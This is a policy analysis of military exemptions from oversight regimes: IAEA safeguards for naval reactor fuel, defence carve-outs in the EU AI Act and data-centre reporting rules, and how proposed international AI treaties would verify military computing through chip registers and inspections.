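The state must first inform the IAEA of the activity and give two assurances. One is that the military use will not break any promise to keep that material for peaceful purposes. This assurance matters most for imported uranium. The other is that nobody will use the material to make nuclear explosives while it is exempt.

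The state and the IAEA must then make an arrangement that suspends safeguards "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity". The arrangement must identify, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances of the suspension. Safeguards apply again "as soon as the nuclear material is reintroduced into a peaceful nuclear activity". Until then, the IAEA must be "kept informed of the total quantity and composition" of the exempt material in the country, and of any exports.

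The IAEA must agree to each arrangement, but only on matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. Its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The IAEA can therefore insist on knowing how many kilograms are exempt, but it cannot ask what the submarine does or object to the country having one.

Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty has none of these conditions.

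| | Article 84 | Paragraph 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses covered | All, including weapons | All except nuclear explosives |
| Notice | None required | The state informs the IAEA |
| Agreed terms | None required | An arrangement with the IAEA |
| Record of exempt material | None required | Total quantity and composition |
| Time limit | None stated | Only while the material is in the military activity |
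| Return to safeguards | No express rule | On return to peaceful use |

The time limit in paragraph 14 is weaker than it looks, because the paragraph sets no maximum period and does not define when the military activity begins and ends. The activity could begin when uranium enters the fuel factory or only when the finished fuel enters the submarine. A navy could also keep spent fuel in its own store for decades and argue that it had never returned to peaceful use. The better reading is that fuel in permanent storage is no longer in the military activity, but a careful arrangement would settle this in advance.

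### The version for Euratom's members

Article 14 of Euratom's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Belgium, the Kingdom of Denmark*, known as INFCIRC/193, applies the same conditions to the EU members without nuclear weapons. The main difference is that Euratom takes part. Euratom and the state inform the IAEA together, the state alone gives the two assurances, and Euratom makes the arrangement with the IAEA.

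If Italy, for example, built a nuclear-powered submarine, the Commission would negotiate the terms for exempting the fuel, yet Article 84 would bar its inspectors from the fuel once special processing began. The Court's ruling on HMS Tireless would also place the submarine's reactor outside the Euratom Treaty. The IAEA would still be entitled to know the total quantity and composition of the fuel. The agreement does not specify who must supply this information, but in practice the Italian government, which would be bound by the agreement in its own right, would have to provide it.

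### Canada, Brazil, Australia and South Korea

No country had concluded an arrangement of this kind by November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*.

Canada could have been the first country to use the exemption. Its June 1987 defence white paper proposed buying ten to twelve nuclear-powered submarines of British or French design. The choice of design mattered for safeguards because the British submarines ran on highly enriched uranium and the French ones on low-enriched uranium, which is below 20 per cent uranium-235. The government cancelled the plan in its April 1989 budget, mainly to save money, before it had made any arrangement with the IAEA.

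Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to start talks (IAEA, 2024). Brazil has a joint safeguards agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and ABACC, the two countries' own inspection agency. Article 13 of that agreement corresponds to paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model agreement, but it refers to "special procedures" instead of the non-application of safeguards. This wording suggests that the fuel stays under safeguards in a modified form, though how far it does depends on the procedures, which are still under negotiation.

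At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Brazil said that it had consulted regularly with both agencies since 2022 and that its submarine would use low-enriched uranium. Army Recognition's *Brazil wants 3 nuclear submarines to cut response time* gives 2037 as the target launch year, so there is still time to settle the terms.

Under AUKUS, a pact with Britain and the United States announced in 2021, Australia intends to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes how ordinary safeguards already apply to the preparations. Australia submitted early design information for its planned facilities in March 2023, and in May inspectors visited a naval base and the location of the future construction yard. The IAEA has since collected environmental samples and studied satellite images of the declared locations.

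In November 2024 Australia and the IAEA were still discussing when the exemption would apply, how long it would last and when safeguards would resume. The talks were continuing in June 2026, according to the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026). Under an AUKUS agreement in force since January 2025, Britain and the United States may transfer nuclear material to Australia only once its arrangement with the IAEA is in place, according to the embassy.

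South Korea also formally notified the IAEA, in September 2026, that it wanted to begin consultations (The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026)). They first met for technical talks on 8 October and plan to continue throughout 2027. South Korea wants to import uranium enriched to at most 20 per cent and make the fuel itself. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the United States would not provide nuclear material if the consultations went badly.

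Much of the pressure on Australia and South Korea to comply with paragraph 14 comes from the supplier, which will not provide fuel if they refuse to make an arrangement. Brazil enriches its own uranium, so it does not face the same pressure.

### Weapon-usable fuel, out of sight for decades

Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official and persistent critic of the exemption, argues in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (2026) that the three current programmes will exploit critical weaknesses in the treaty and its safeguards. He expects them to involve several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it at 93 to 97.3 per cent uranium-235.

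The amount of uranium in each submarine is secret, but an invented figure can illustrate the scale. If each of Australia's eight submarines held 400 kg of uranium enriched to 93 per cent, one submarine would contain 372 kg of uranium-235, or about 15 of the IAEA's significant quantities, and the fleet would contain about 119.

The fuel would also be out of inspectors' reach for a long time. The reactors in the newest British and American submarines run for the life of the vessel, roughly 30 years, without refuelling. For fresh highly enriched uranium in civil use, the IAEA normally aims to detect a diversion within a month. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, accepts that this is a real difficulty, and in The Korea Herald's *Seoul, IAEA begin expert talks on nuclear submarine safeguards* he describes the concern as fuel containing a lot of uranium that goes on missions "out of sight of inspectors".

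Low-enriched fuel reduces the danger, because nobody can make a practical bomb from it without enriching it further. But reaching 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to get from natural uranium to 93 per cent, so a country with its own enrichment plant could enrich a diverted stock to weapons grade fairly quickly. Brazil has such a plant, and the United States has promised to support a process that would lead to enrichment for civilian use in South Korea, which does not yet have one.

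### What the entry and exit figures can prove

Supporters of the exemption reply that the IAEA will know how much uranium is exempted and can check how much comes back. Grossi said in The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns* that inspectors must find technical ways to ensure that the uranium that left harbour is the same when it returns.

The two amounts cannot be exactly the same, because the reactor consumes uranium. The balance for one of the invented submarines might look like this:

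| Line of the balance | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|
| On entry | 372 |
| Consumed in the reactor | −150 |
| Expected on exit | 222 |

Suppose the navy secretly removed 25 kg, one significant quantity, and declared that the reactor had consumed 175 kg. The spent fuel would then contain 197 kg, consistent with the false declaration. To detect this, inspectors would need an independent estimate of consumption. They could calculate one from the reactor's power record, but that would reveal how heavily the submarine had been used. They could also analyse a sample of the spent fuel, since a reactor turns some uranium-235 into uranium-236 and the proportion of uranium-236 shows how much the fuel has burned, but the navy would have to let them sample fuel whose design is secret.

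The entry figure can also be uncertain. The submarines built in Australia will receive complete, welded power units, so inspectors could not weigh the uranium inside. Unless they find another method, they will have to rely on the quantity that Australia and its supplier declare. In South Korea, inspectors could measure the uranium before it went into the fuel, if the exemption began only after fuel manufacture.

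A welded unit also makes theft much harder. To divert the fuel, Australia would have to take a submarine out of service, cut into the reactor and separate the uranium chemically in a plant it does not have. These physical obstacles protect against Australian diversion better than the arithmetic does. They would protect less well against a country that makes its own fuel and handles it before it is sealed in a reactor. Later applicants may cite the terms Australia obtains. Rauf makes a similar point about precedent in InDepthNews, arguing that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements are critical for every treaty member without nuclear weapons.

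The AUKUS partners told the IAEA's Board of Governors in June 2026 that the agency would be able to confirm that Australia had not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden any nuclear activities. That is the right standard, and it requires more than two matching figures, but nobody can test the claim until the arrangement exists.

### Who must approve an arrangement

Under paragraph 14, a state makes its arrangement "in agreement with the Agency". The paragraph does not specify whether "the Agency" means the Director General, who runs the IAEA, or its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states.

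At the IAEA Board meeting on 18 November 2026, China's ambassador, Li Song, said that the Board and all member states should decide how the IAEA monitors South Korea's submarine fuel. The United States replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate such arrangements, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The AUKUS partners had made the same argument in March, when they said that the IAEA could negotiate "directly and in-confidence" with a member state (Australian Embassy in Vienna).

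China has a strategic reason to delay submarines that might one day operate against its navy. That does not make its legal argument wrong, but paragraph 14 gives the IAEA's full membership no role and requires the agency to agree "as promptly as possible". The American argument is also incomplete, because the power to negotiate a text does not necessarily include the power to conclude it.

Grossi has taken a middle course. He negotiates in private but has said he will send each finished arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action". The AUKUS partners and the EU support this. The phrase "appropriate action" does not settle whether the Board would have to approve the arrangement or could simply take note of it.

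Whether the Board votes matters because a vote would let other countries examine the terms before they become a precedent, though it would not give them a veto over the submarines. Paragraph 14 rules out any approval of the military activity, so the Board could reject only the terms for reporting and for the return to safeguards.

### A known quantity and a secret use

If Australia's arrangement follows paragraph 14, the IAEA will know the total amount of exempt uranium in the country and its enrichment. Australia will have to update the agency as submarines enter or leave service, but will not have to disclose where they sail. Anyone who knows the total and the number of submarines can work out the average amount of uranium in each. For example, eight submarines containing 3,200 kg would average 400 kg each.

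The public may never see that total unless Australia publishes it, as Britain did with its military stock in 1998. As under Britain's agreement, the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential, and any summaries it publishes may cover only material under safeguards. The use of the fuel would be secret even from the IAEA.

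## Defence exemptions in EU rules on AI and data centres

A state that exempts submarine fuel under the IAEA's model agreement must still tell the agency the total amount exempted. Two EU laws exempt military computing without requiring a similar total. One is the AI Act, adopted in 2024, which sets rules for AI systems and the models inside them. The other is the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, which has a scheme for collecting yearly figures from data centres. That scheme is the closest thing the EU has to an inventory of computing sites.

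### What "exclusively" covers

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3), quoted from *Article 2* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the Act). The exemption applies whether the armed forces or a private company carries out the activity.

Because of the words "in so far", the Act can apply to a program in one office but not in another. Recital 24, a passage in the preamble that guides interpretation, covers several such cases. The table applies the recital to a program that recognises faces in video.

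| What happens | Seller | User |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells it only to an army | Exempt | Exempt |
| A company sells it to an army and a police force | Must comply | Army exempt, police must comply |
| An intelligence service adopts a program made for the police | Must comply for the police market | Intelligence service exempt |
| An army lends its own program to border guards | Exempt for the original sale | Border guards must make sure it complies |

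Under recital 24, a military system enters the Act's scope when someone uses it, even temporarily, for another purpose, such as policing or humanitarian work. The new user must then make it comply. This may be difficult because a border agency, for example, cannot easily reconstruct how a defence company chose and checked the training data years earlier.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not require notice when a system moves between civil use and defence or national security use. Britain had to notify the IAEA before it withdrew a milligram of plutonium from safeguards, but an intelligence service can adopt a civil AI system without notifying the EU. When a system moves into civil use, the first record may be the new user's entry in the EU database of high-risk AI systems, if the system requires one.

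In that database, entries on policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can consult. The legislators could have created a similar section for military systems, with tighter access, but they left those systems out altogether.

The boundary between national security and policing is also hard to draw. The AI Act exempts national security but not public security, although the EU definitions of both refer to threats against the basic institutions of the state and society, as the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou notes in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). The Court of Justice distinguishes them by how serious and specific the threat is. Vogiatzoglou points out that a developer cannot apply that test when it puts a product on the market, because the threat a customer will use it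 against may not exist yet.

### A model trained for a ministry

The Act comes closest to accounting for compute in its separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other products. Large language models are the main example. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must document, among other things, how much compute it used for training. If training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. A cluster running at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would take about 116 days to reach that total.

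The military exclusion in Article 2(3) refers only to "AI systems", while the exclusion for scientific research in Article 2(6) refers to both AI systems and AI models, so the drafters could have exempted models from military use too. On a literal reading, a company that trains a language model and sells it to a defence ministry must follow the rules for models, even though the software the ministry builds with it is exempt.

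A ministry that trains a model with its own staff and keeps it would probably have no duties, because they apply to whoever supplies a model on the market. A ministry that commissions a model might also count as its developer, depending on the contract. If the contractor counts as the supplier, the government could rely on another sentence in Article 2(3), which protects member states' powers over national security whatever type of entity they entrust with the work. That argument is strong for a model that analyses intercepted messages but weaker for one that plans an army's supply of spare parts, because the sentence mentions national security but not defence.

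The easiest case is a commercial model that a ministry licenses along with thousands of other customers. Its developer must comply with the rules for models, so the Commission can learn how much compute went into training it, but would not learn how much the ministry later used to run it.

### How the exclusion grew

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 exempted only AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. National governments in the Council added exemptions for defence and national security. Verfassungsblog traces the wording to 2021, when governments proposed an almost identical clause for a law on privacy in electronic communications that never passed. The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating position kept the narrower military exemption, but the governments' version prevailed in the final talks.

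Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, produced an early compromise text. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) objected that the text's scope was unclear, for example regarding companies that develop military AI without a government contract. The final text resolves this by exempting systems put on the market exclusively for military purposes, regardless of who puts them there.

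ECNL also asked whether the exclusion would extend to activities without lethal force, such as peacekeeping. The exclusion in the final article does not depend on whether lethal force is used, but recital 24 lists humanitarian use among the purposes that bring a system back under the Act. It is therefore unclear whether the Act covers an army that uses AI to plan food deliveries after an earthquake.

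The governments justify the exemption in the preamble on the grounds that national security is each member's own responsibility and that, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. This is a reasonable argument against EU rules for the battlefield, but it is less persuasive as a reason to exempt the armed forces from keeping records, because the laws of war do not require anyone to record how much compute a model used.

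Critics, including ECNL and disability-rights campaigners, fear that governments will invoke national security too broadly, for matters such as border management. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus scandal, in which governments invoked national security to avoid scrutiny of their use of spyware. She nevertheless doubts that the exclusion will matter much, because intelligence services depend on commercial developers, who may find it unprofitable to build a product for them alone, and because EU data-protection law still applies to much of the work.

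Suppliers with both military and civilian customers can sell them the same system, because an army may buy a product that complies with the Act. Her claim that these suppliers will have to develop at least two systems therefore goes too far. Her point about data protection is also of little use in accounting for compute, because those rules protect personal data, and chips hold none until someone loads it.

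### Treaty law and the 2020 judgments

Two treaty articles support defence exemptions in EU rules. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a state to withhold security information and protect its arms industry, and carries over Article 223 of the 1957 treaty that created the European Economic Community.

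On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice held in two judgments that Article 4(2) does not exempt everything governments do for national security from EU law, although governments have often treated it as if it did.

*Privacy International* concerned a British law that let ministers order telecoms companies to hand over bulk data to the intelligence agencies. The data showed who contacted whom, when and from where. Britain argued that EU rules did not cover the law because it concerned national security. The Court held that a directive on privacy in electronic communications applied, because Britain had imposed duties on companies that the directive regulates. It then found that the directive did not allow such indiscriminate transfers.

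*La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to store similar data. The Court again applied the directive to these security laws, but it restricted governments less. A state that faces a serious present or foreseeable threat to national security may order companies to store everyone's data for a limited time, subject to independent review.

The Court distinguished both cases from surveillance that a state carries out itself without imposing duties on the companies, which the directive does not cover. Verfassungsblog summarises the result as an exception only for purely governmental practices that involve no private actor. This is slightly too broad, because the distinction depended on whether the company had a legal duty, not on whether a company was involved.

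Vogiatzoglou also argues that the AI Act's exclusion conflicts with these judgments because it covers private companies. This is doubtful. The Court was interpreting a directive that excluded "activities of the State". It contrasted this with an older data-protection law that had excluded security work regardless of who did it, and it treated the difference in wording as important. That reasoning does not oblige the EU to regulate every private company it could. The judgments prevent governments from claiming exemptions that are not in the legislation, but they do not clearly limit which exemptions the EU's legislators can include.

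### What data centres report

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* applies to data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kW. This is the total nominal demand of the servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling. Operators had to report for the first time by 15 September 2024 and must now report by 15 May each year.

Each return gives the centre's name, owner, operator, municipality and opening date. It also gives the installed power, floor area, annual energy and water use, share of renewable energy and storage capacity. The Commission can see every return, and each member state can see those from its own territory. The public gets only national and EU totals and averages.

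A second regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), adds a public label that grades how efficiently each centre uses energy and water. It appeared on 21 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Data Centres*, Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine it before it could enter into force. Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026), dated 9 November, still called it a proposal and said the first labels were expected from 15 August 2027. The labels will not disclose each centre's total electricity consumption, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026).

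Coverage has been poor. About 770 centres reported in the first round, roughly 36 per cent of those eligible, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. That implies nearly 1,400 eligible centres did not report. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that worries about confidentiality compromised reporting in the second round, and that the quality of the figures was still in doubt in September 2026.

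Even the 36 per cent coverage rate is weak evidence about military sites. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by consultants for the European Commission, compared the number of returns with an estimate of how many centres exist. Its sources for baseline figures included the trade press and Data Center Map, a commercial directory in which operators submit most of the entries. A defence ministry has no reason to list a secret centre there. Such a centre would probably be missing from both the estimate and the returns, so the coverage rate could reach 100 per cent however much military computing existed.

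### Power is not a count of chips

Two data centres that report the same installed computing power can hold very different numbers of AI chips. Leaving aside storage and network equipment, a bank could use 10 MW to run 20,000 ordinary servers that draw 500 watts each and contain no AI chips. An AI company could use the same 10 MW to run 1,000 servers that draw 10 kW and contain eight AI chips each, for a total of 8,000 chips. A newer chip that draws twice as much power would halve that number to 4,000, although those chips might do more work than the 8,000 they replaced.

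Other figures in the return narrow the possibilities. AI servers draw a lot of power for the space they occupy, so 10 MW in a small computer room suggests AI. If the equipment used 80 GWh in a year, it ran at about 91 per cent of its capacity on average, which is consistent with either a cluster that trains models day and night or cryptocurrency mining.

Operators must also report server performance, but the SERT test used for this measures a server's ordinary processors, memory and storage, not its AI chips. Two servers with the same ordinary processors could get similar scores even if one also held eight AI chips. Operators must report this figure only for servers installed since the regulation took effect in 2024.

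Operators also had to report how much data entered and left the centre. These figures could have helped identify training clusters, which can use a lot of power for months while sending little data out. The draft of the second regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), removed the requirement because some operators found the figures difficult to provide.

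The threshold leaves out small clusters. If each eight-chip server needs 10 kW, a site with 49 servers and 392 chips needs 490 kW and does not have to report. Since each location counts separately, a company with ten such sites could have 3,920 AI chips without filing a return.

The scheme's purpose is to measure energy and water use, so these gaps don't make it a failure. But it would provide only a partial list of buildings to visit for a compute register.

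### The exemption for defence and civil protection

Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive exempts data centres from reporting if they are "used for" defence and civil protection, or if they serve others "exclusively" for that purpose. In a guide for operators, EUDCA, the European data-centre industry's association, takes this to mean that defence or civil protection must be the centre's only function. The wording leaves some doubt, because "exclusively" comes after "used for" and may not apply to it. EUDCA's reading is still the better one, because if partial use were enough, a cloud company with one army customer could stop reporting.

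The 2024 regulation contained no defence clause of its own. The draft of March 2026 added an exemption for centres that support the defence and civil protection of a member state, wherever in the EU they are. A centre in Finland that serves only the French army would be exempt. It is less clear whether a centre in Germany used only by American forces would qualify, because the clause refers to the defence "of a Member State". InfoCom reports that the September version keeps an exemption for centres that serve only defence and civil protection.

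This exemption differs from the one in the AI Act. The directive does not mention national security or intelligence, so a domestic security service that is not part of the armed forces would find it hard to call its data centre a defence site. It would need another ground for exemption, such as national secrecy law or Article 346. The directive does exempt civil protection, such as flood warnings, which the AI Act treats as an ordinary civil use.

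The rules do not require an exempt operator to declare that it is exempt. If the Commission has no return for a large building, the operator may be exempt, below the threshold or ignoring the law. Subtracting the returns from national electricity use would not give the exempt share either, because most civil centres also did not report.

If a ministry instead rents space in a shared data centre, the operator must report for the whole site because it also serves other customers, and the totals include the ministry's servers. The report does not name the tenants or separate their use. The Commission therefore gets only a combined figure for civil and defence use, whereas it gets a full account of the civil part of a French nuclear plant that handles both civil and defence material.

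The ministry could avoid this by moving its servers to a separate building on the same campus. Each data centre on a campus files its own return, so the military building would drop out of the scheme while the civil ones would keep reporting.

### A contractor that runs a ministry's cluster

Suppose a private company operates a 20 MW cluster that serves only a defence ministry. The AI Act does not cover the cluster's AI systems, and the company does not have to report under the energy scheme. Both exemptions depend on the defence purpose, so they still apply when the ministry hires a company.

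If the EU created a compute register that required every operator of AI chips to report, with no clause on defence, the reasoning of the 2020 judgments would apply, even though those judgments concerned duties imposed by national laws. A company subject to EU rules is not exempt just because its work serves national security. To withhold the chip count, the government would have to rely on Article 346 and claim that the count would harm the essential interests of its security. The Commission would then at least know that a count was being withheld, and it could challenge the claim in court. According to Verfassungsblog, the Court interprets such exceptions strictly.

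If soldiers ran the cluster, the government could argue more convincingly that running it was the state's own activity. But that argument has limits, because the Court ruled in 2021, in a case about a Slovenian soldier's guard duty, that EU rules on working time apply to some peacetime work in the armed forces. Ordinary EU law therefore does not exclude the armed forces as completely as the Euratom judgments do. Under those judgments, a private contractor's involvement would probably make no difference.

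A register without a defence clause would give ministries a reason to bring their clusters in-house. But governments would probably demand a clause like the one in the AI Act, which applies "regardless of the type of entity". With that wording, a contractor would be exempt from the start, without the government having to claim anything, and the Court could examine only whether the cluster's purpose was exclusively military.

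### The American rule on military ties

In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that treated military customers very differently. It set conditions under which approved data-centre operators, called *validated end users*, could import advanced American AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind the wider package that included the rule and would not enforce it, but the text was still in the published regulations in August 2026 (CustomsMobile, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*).

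Besides disclosing information, an operator, including its parent companies and subsidiaries, must "be free of ties" to the foreign military and military-intelligence bodies defined in American export law. Joint research counts as a tie. The operator must also report joint ventures with companies based in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, and any ownership stakes held by such companies, except very small ones.

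The American rule requires operators to submit a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" every 1 February and 1 August. The accounting covers the number and type of advanced chips bought, transferred and installed, as well as losses through damage, failure, relocation and resale. This is close to a material balance, with receipts, removals and a closing stock. The EU scheme has no equivalent. The American rule contains no exemption for chips that serve an allied country's defence ministry.

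The United States could ask operators to report because it controlled the supply of chips. An operator that did not want to report could give up its approved status and apply for ordinary export licences. The EU does not have this control over companies that buy chips made elsewhere, so an EU register would have to rely on a legal duty to report.

It is unclear whether a European company could have served its own country's armed forces and kept its approved status. The American definition of a military end user covers national armed services, which, read literally, includes the French army. But the definition comes from a section that restricts exports to a short list of countries, including China, so the drafters probably meant only those countries' forces. On that reading, a French contractor with approved status could have run a cluster for the French defence ministry, and would have had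 to report the number of chips to the US government but not to the European Commission.

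## How proposed AI agreements treat military computing

EU law can exempt a data centre from the rules entirely if it serves a defence purpose. Researchers who design international limits on AI have mostly avoided such exemptions because their proposals are meant for rival states, each of which would want to know how the other's armed forces and intelligence services use their chips.

### A draft treaty without a military exemption

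The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that believes AI much smarter than humans would threaten human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs need no approval. None of the articles exempts armed forces or intelligence agencies, and the limits bind governments as well as the companies on their territory.

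The draft also contains a compute register. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each state must submit the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of these chips, and it must update the list at least every 90 days. It must also give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for approval. Broken chips remain on the register until inspectors certify their destruction.

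This threshold is far below the EU's, under which a site with 392 AI chips can go unreported. The definition also covers machines unrelated to AI. It includes "every supercomputer", so a computer that simulates nuclear warheads would be on the register.

Military sites get special inspection terms. Under Article VII, facilities that matter for national security may have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The commentary explains that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring and that lighter terms would make the agreement easier for them to accept, but acknowledges that other members may find the different treatment unfair. Even under these terms, if the coalition's technical staff conclude that they cannot tell what a site's chips are doing, the chips must be switched off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

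The rules on training would be harder for a defence ministry to accept. A ministry that wanted to train a model on intelligence reports, using 10²³ FLOP, would have to give the technical staff supervised access to all the code and data. It would then need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. The commentary mentions classified data among the secrets that the access rules should protect, so the drafters saw the problem. It is still hard to imagine either government letting the other's inspector approve such a run.

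The draft is weakest on sites that a state has not declared. Any member can ask for a *challenge inspection*, and the host must then open the suspected site within 24 hours. But the coalition's Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own military sites. The Western European Union's control of nuclear weapons had a similar flaw because it depended on a notification that France could withhold.

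Scher and colleagues make up for this with other sources of information. Each side would keep using its own satellites and spies. The agreement would also protect whistleblowers, whom the drafters consider useful for military facilities that foreign intelligence cannot penetrate. The drafters expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, so inspectors could compare a sample of past sales records with the register. New chips would be tracked from the factory.

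### Known clusters and hidden ones

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from the logic of verification rather than a treaty text. They consider any job that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, and the party under inspection may be a government. To show that it has kept to a rule, that party must satisfy the inspectors on four points:

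1. It used its declared chips in the way it claims.
2. That use complied with the rule.
3. The declared clusters did no other large job.
4. No large cluster is missing from the declaration.

An exemption for military clusters would defeat the fourth point, and a state that wanted to break the rule would choose the weakest point. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a false declaration, an 80 per cent chance of catching an extra job on a declared cluster and a 60 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster. A careful violator would build a hidden cluster, so the scheme would have about a 60 per cent chance of catching it. If military clusters were exempt, the violator would use one of those instead and the chance would fall to zero, however good the civil inspections were.

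Baker and colleagues add that a narrower claim needs fewer checks. A state that wants to prove only that a certain model came from a certain training run does not have to account for every other cluster in the country. A scheme restricted to civil data centres could therefore support claims about what civil operators did, but not the claim that nobody in the country trained a larger model.

The same framework could also be used to verify a rule aimed at the armed forces. One of its examples is a restriction on frontier models specialised for military purposes. Inspectors might check compliance by looking for weapons data in the training material. The paper warns, as Sastry and colleagues do, that narrow military tasks often need only small models.

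*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier study from the same institute as the draft treaty, focuses mainly on state programmes. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will be involved in the major AI projects of the future and that well-resourced states will try to evade the checks. They are more worried than Baker and colleagues about small sites, because a state could spread one training run over several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each. On that view, even a military exemption limited to "small" clusters would be unsafe.

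In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume a hard case, in which militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and future treaties may have to regulate even those uses in detail. They then ask which agreements states could still verify. Their answer depends more on the kind of machine than on who owns it. They think five years of serious effort could make rules for computing in data centres verifiable. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification after the same effort, because a weapon is mobile and its owner has strong reasons to keep its software secret.

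An army's training cluster and the drone that runs the resulting model would therefore fall on different sides of the line. This division is more useful than one between civil and military computing, because a data centre stays in one place and needs a visible power supply whoever runs it.

### Counting chips without reading the work

All these designs have to give inspectors enough information without giving away military secrets. They offer several methods, which reveal different things.

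| Method | What inspectors learn | What stays secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and sealing chips | Number, type and location | All the work | Gives only an upper limit on the work |
| Limiting the connections between chips | That separate groups cannot efficiently train one model | Code, data and models | One group may be enough |
| Measuring power use | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Code, data and models | Different jobs can look alike |
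| Re-running samples in a joint facility | Whether the declared work is genuine | Code, data and models, if the facility is secure | Both sides must trust the facility |

Counting chips is the simplest method. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which inspectors visit a data centre, count its chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leaves. They say that states could start immediately. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites arms-control inspections as a precedent, in which inspectors counted warheads on missiles and weapons on bombers during a limited number of highly structured visits. It also proposes adopting the IAEA's seals, each of which has a unique identifier and shows whether anyone has opened it. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in use, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

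A rival can learn from a chip count where a military cluster is and how large it is, which could help it choose targets in a war. Baker and colleagues think states could live with this risk, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They consider a list of chips much less sensitive than an account of what the chips do, which would include the models themselves. The nuclear comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Missile silos are hard to hide from satellites, so listing them revealed little, whereas an intelligence service may have a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building.

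Another method would hide even the exact address. A chip can prove its approximate position by answering signals from several known servers, because signals take longer to travel further. The chip signs its answers with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's position, and that today's chips probably need better protection against this.

A chip count does not show how the chips are used, and a large cluster can quickly exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 running at half its rated speed performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so 5,000 of them would pass that limit in less than five days.

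Limits on connections between chips are meant to narrow this gap without revealing any code. Training usually requires chips to exchange large amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires much less. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but allow very little data in and out of the group. A military site could keep using its existing models without inspectors seeing any prompts or answers. However, 128 H100s at half speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in about six months, so a limit that low would require smaller groups.

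### Managed access

Verification eventually requires inspectors to enter a facility. Arms-control treaties handle this through *managed access*, in which the host controls what inspectors see as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came with. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a state cover sensitive equipment and displays. In their proposal, the members of the inspection team need the inspected state's approval, and they may report only what is relevant to the agreement. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

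They also cite a 1987 nuclear missile treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of certain former missile factories for thirteen years. The inspectors could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases x-ray it, but they could not enter the factories.

This worked because a missile has to leave through the gate. A trained model can leave on a storage device or over a data cable, so guards at the gate of a data centre can watch for chips but not for models. They could also record the building's electricity supply and heat output, though these figures show only how busy the chips are. The drafters think inspectors would need some combination of cameras, monitoring inside the chips and in-person visits.

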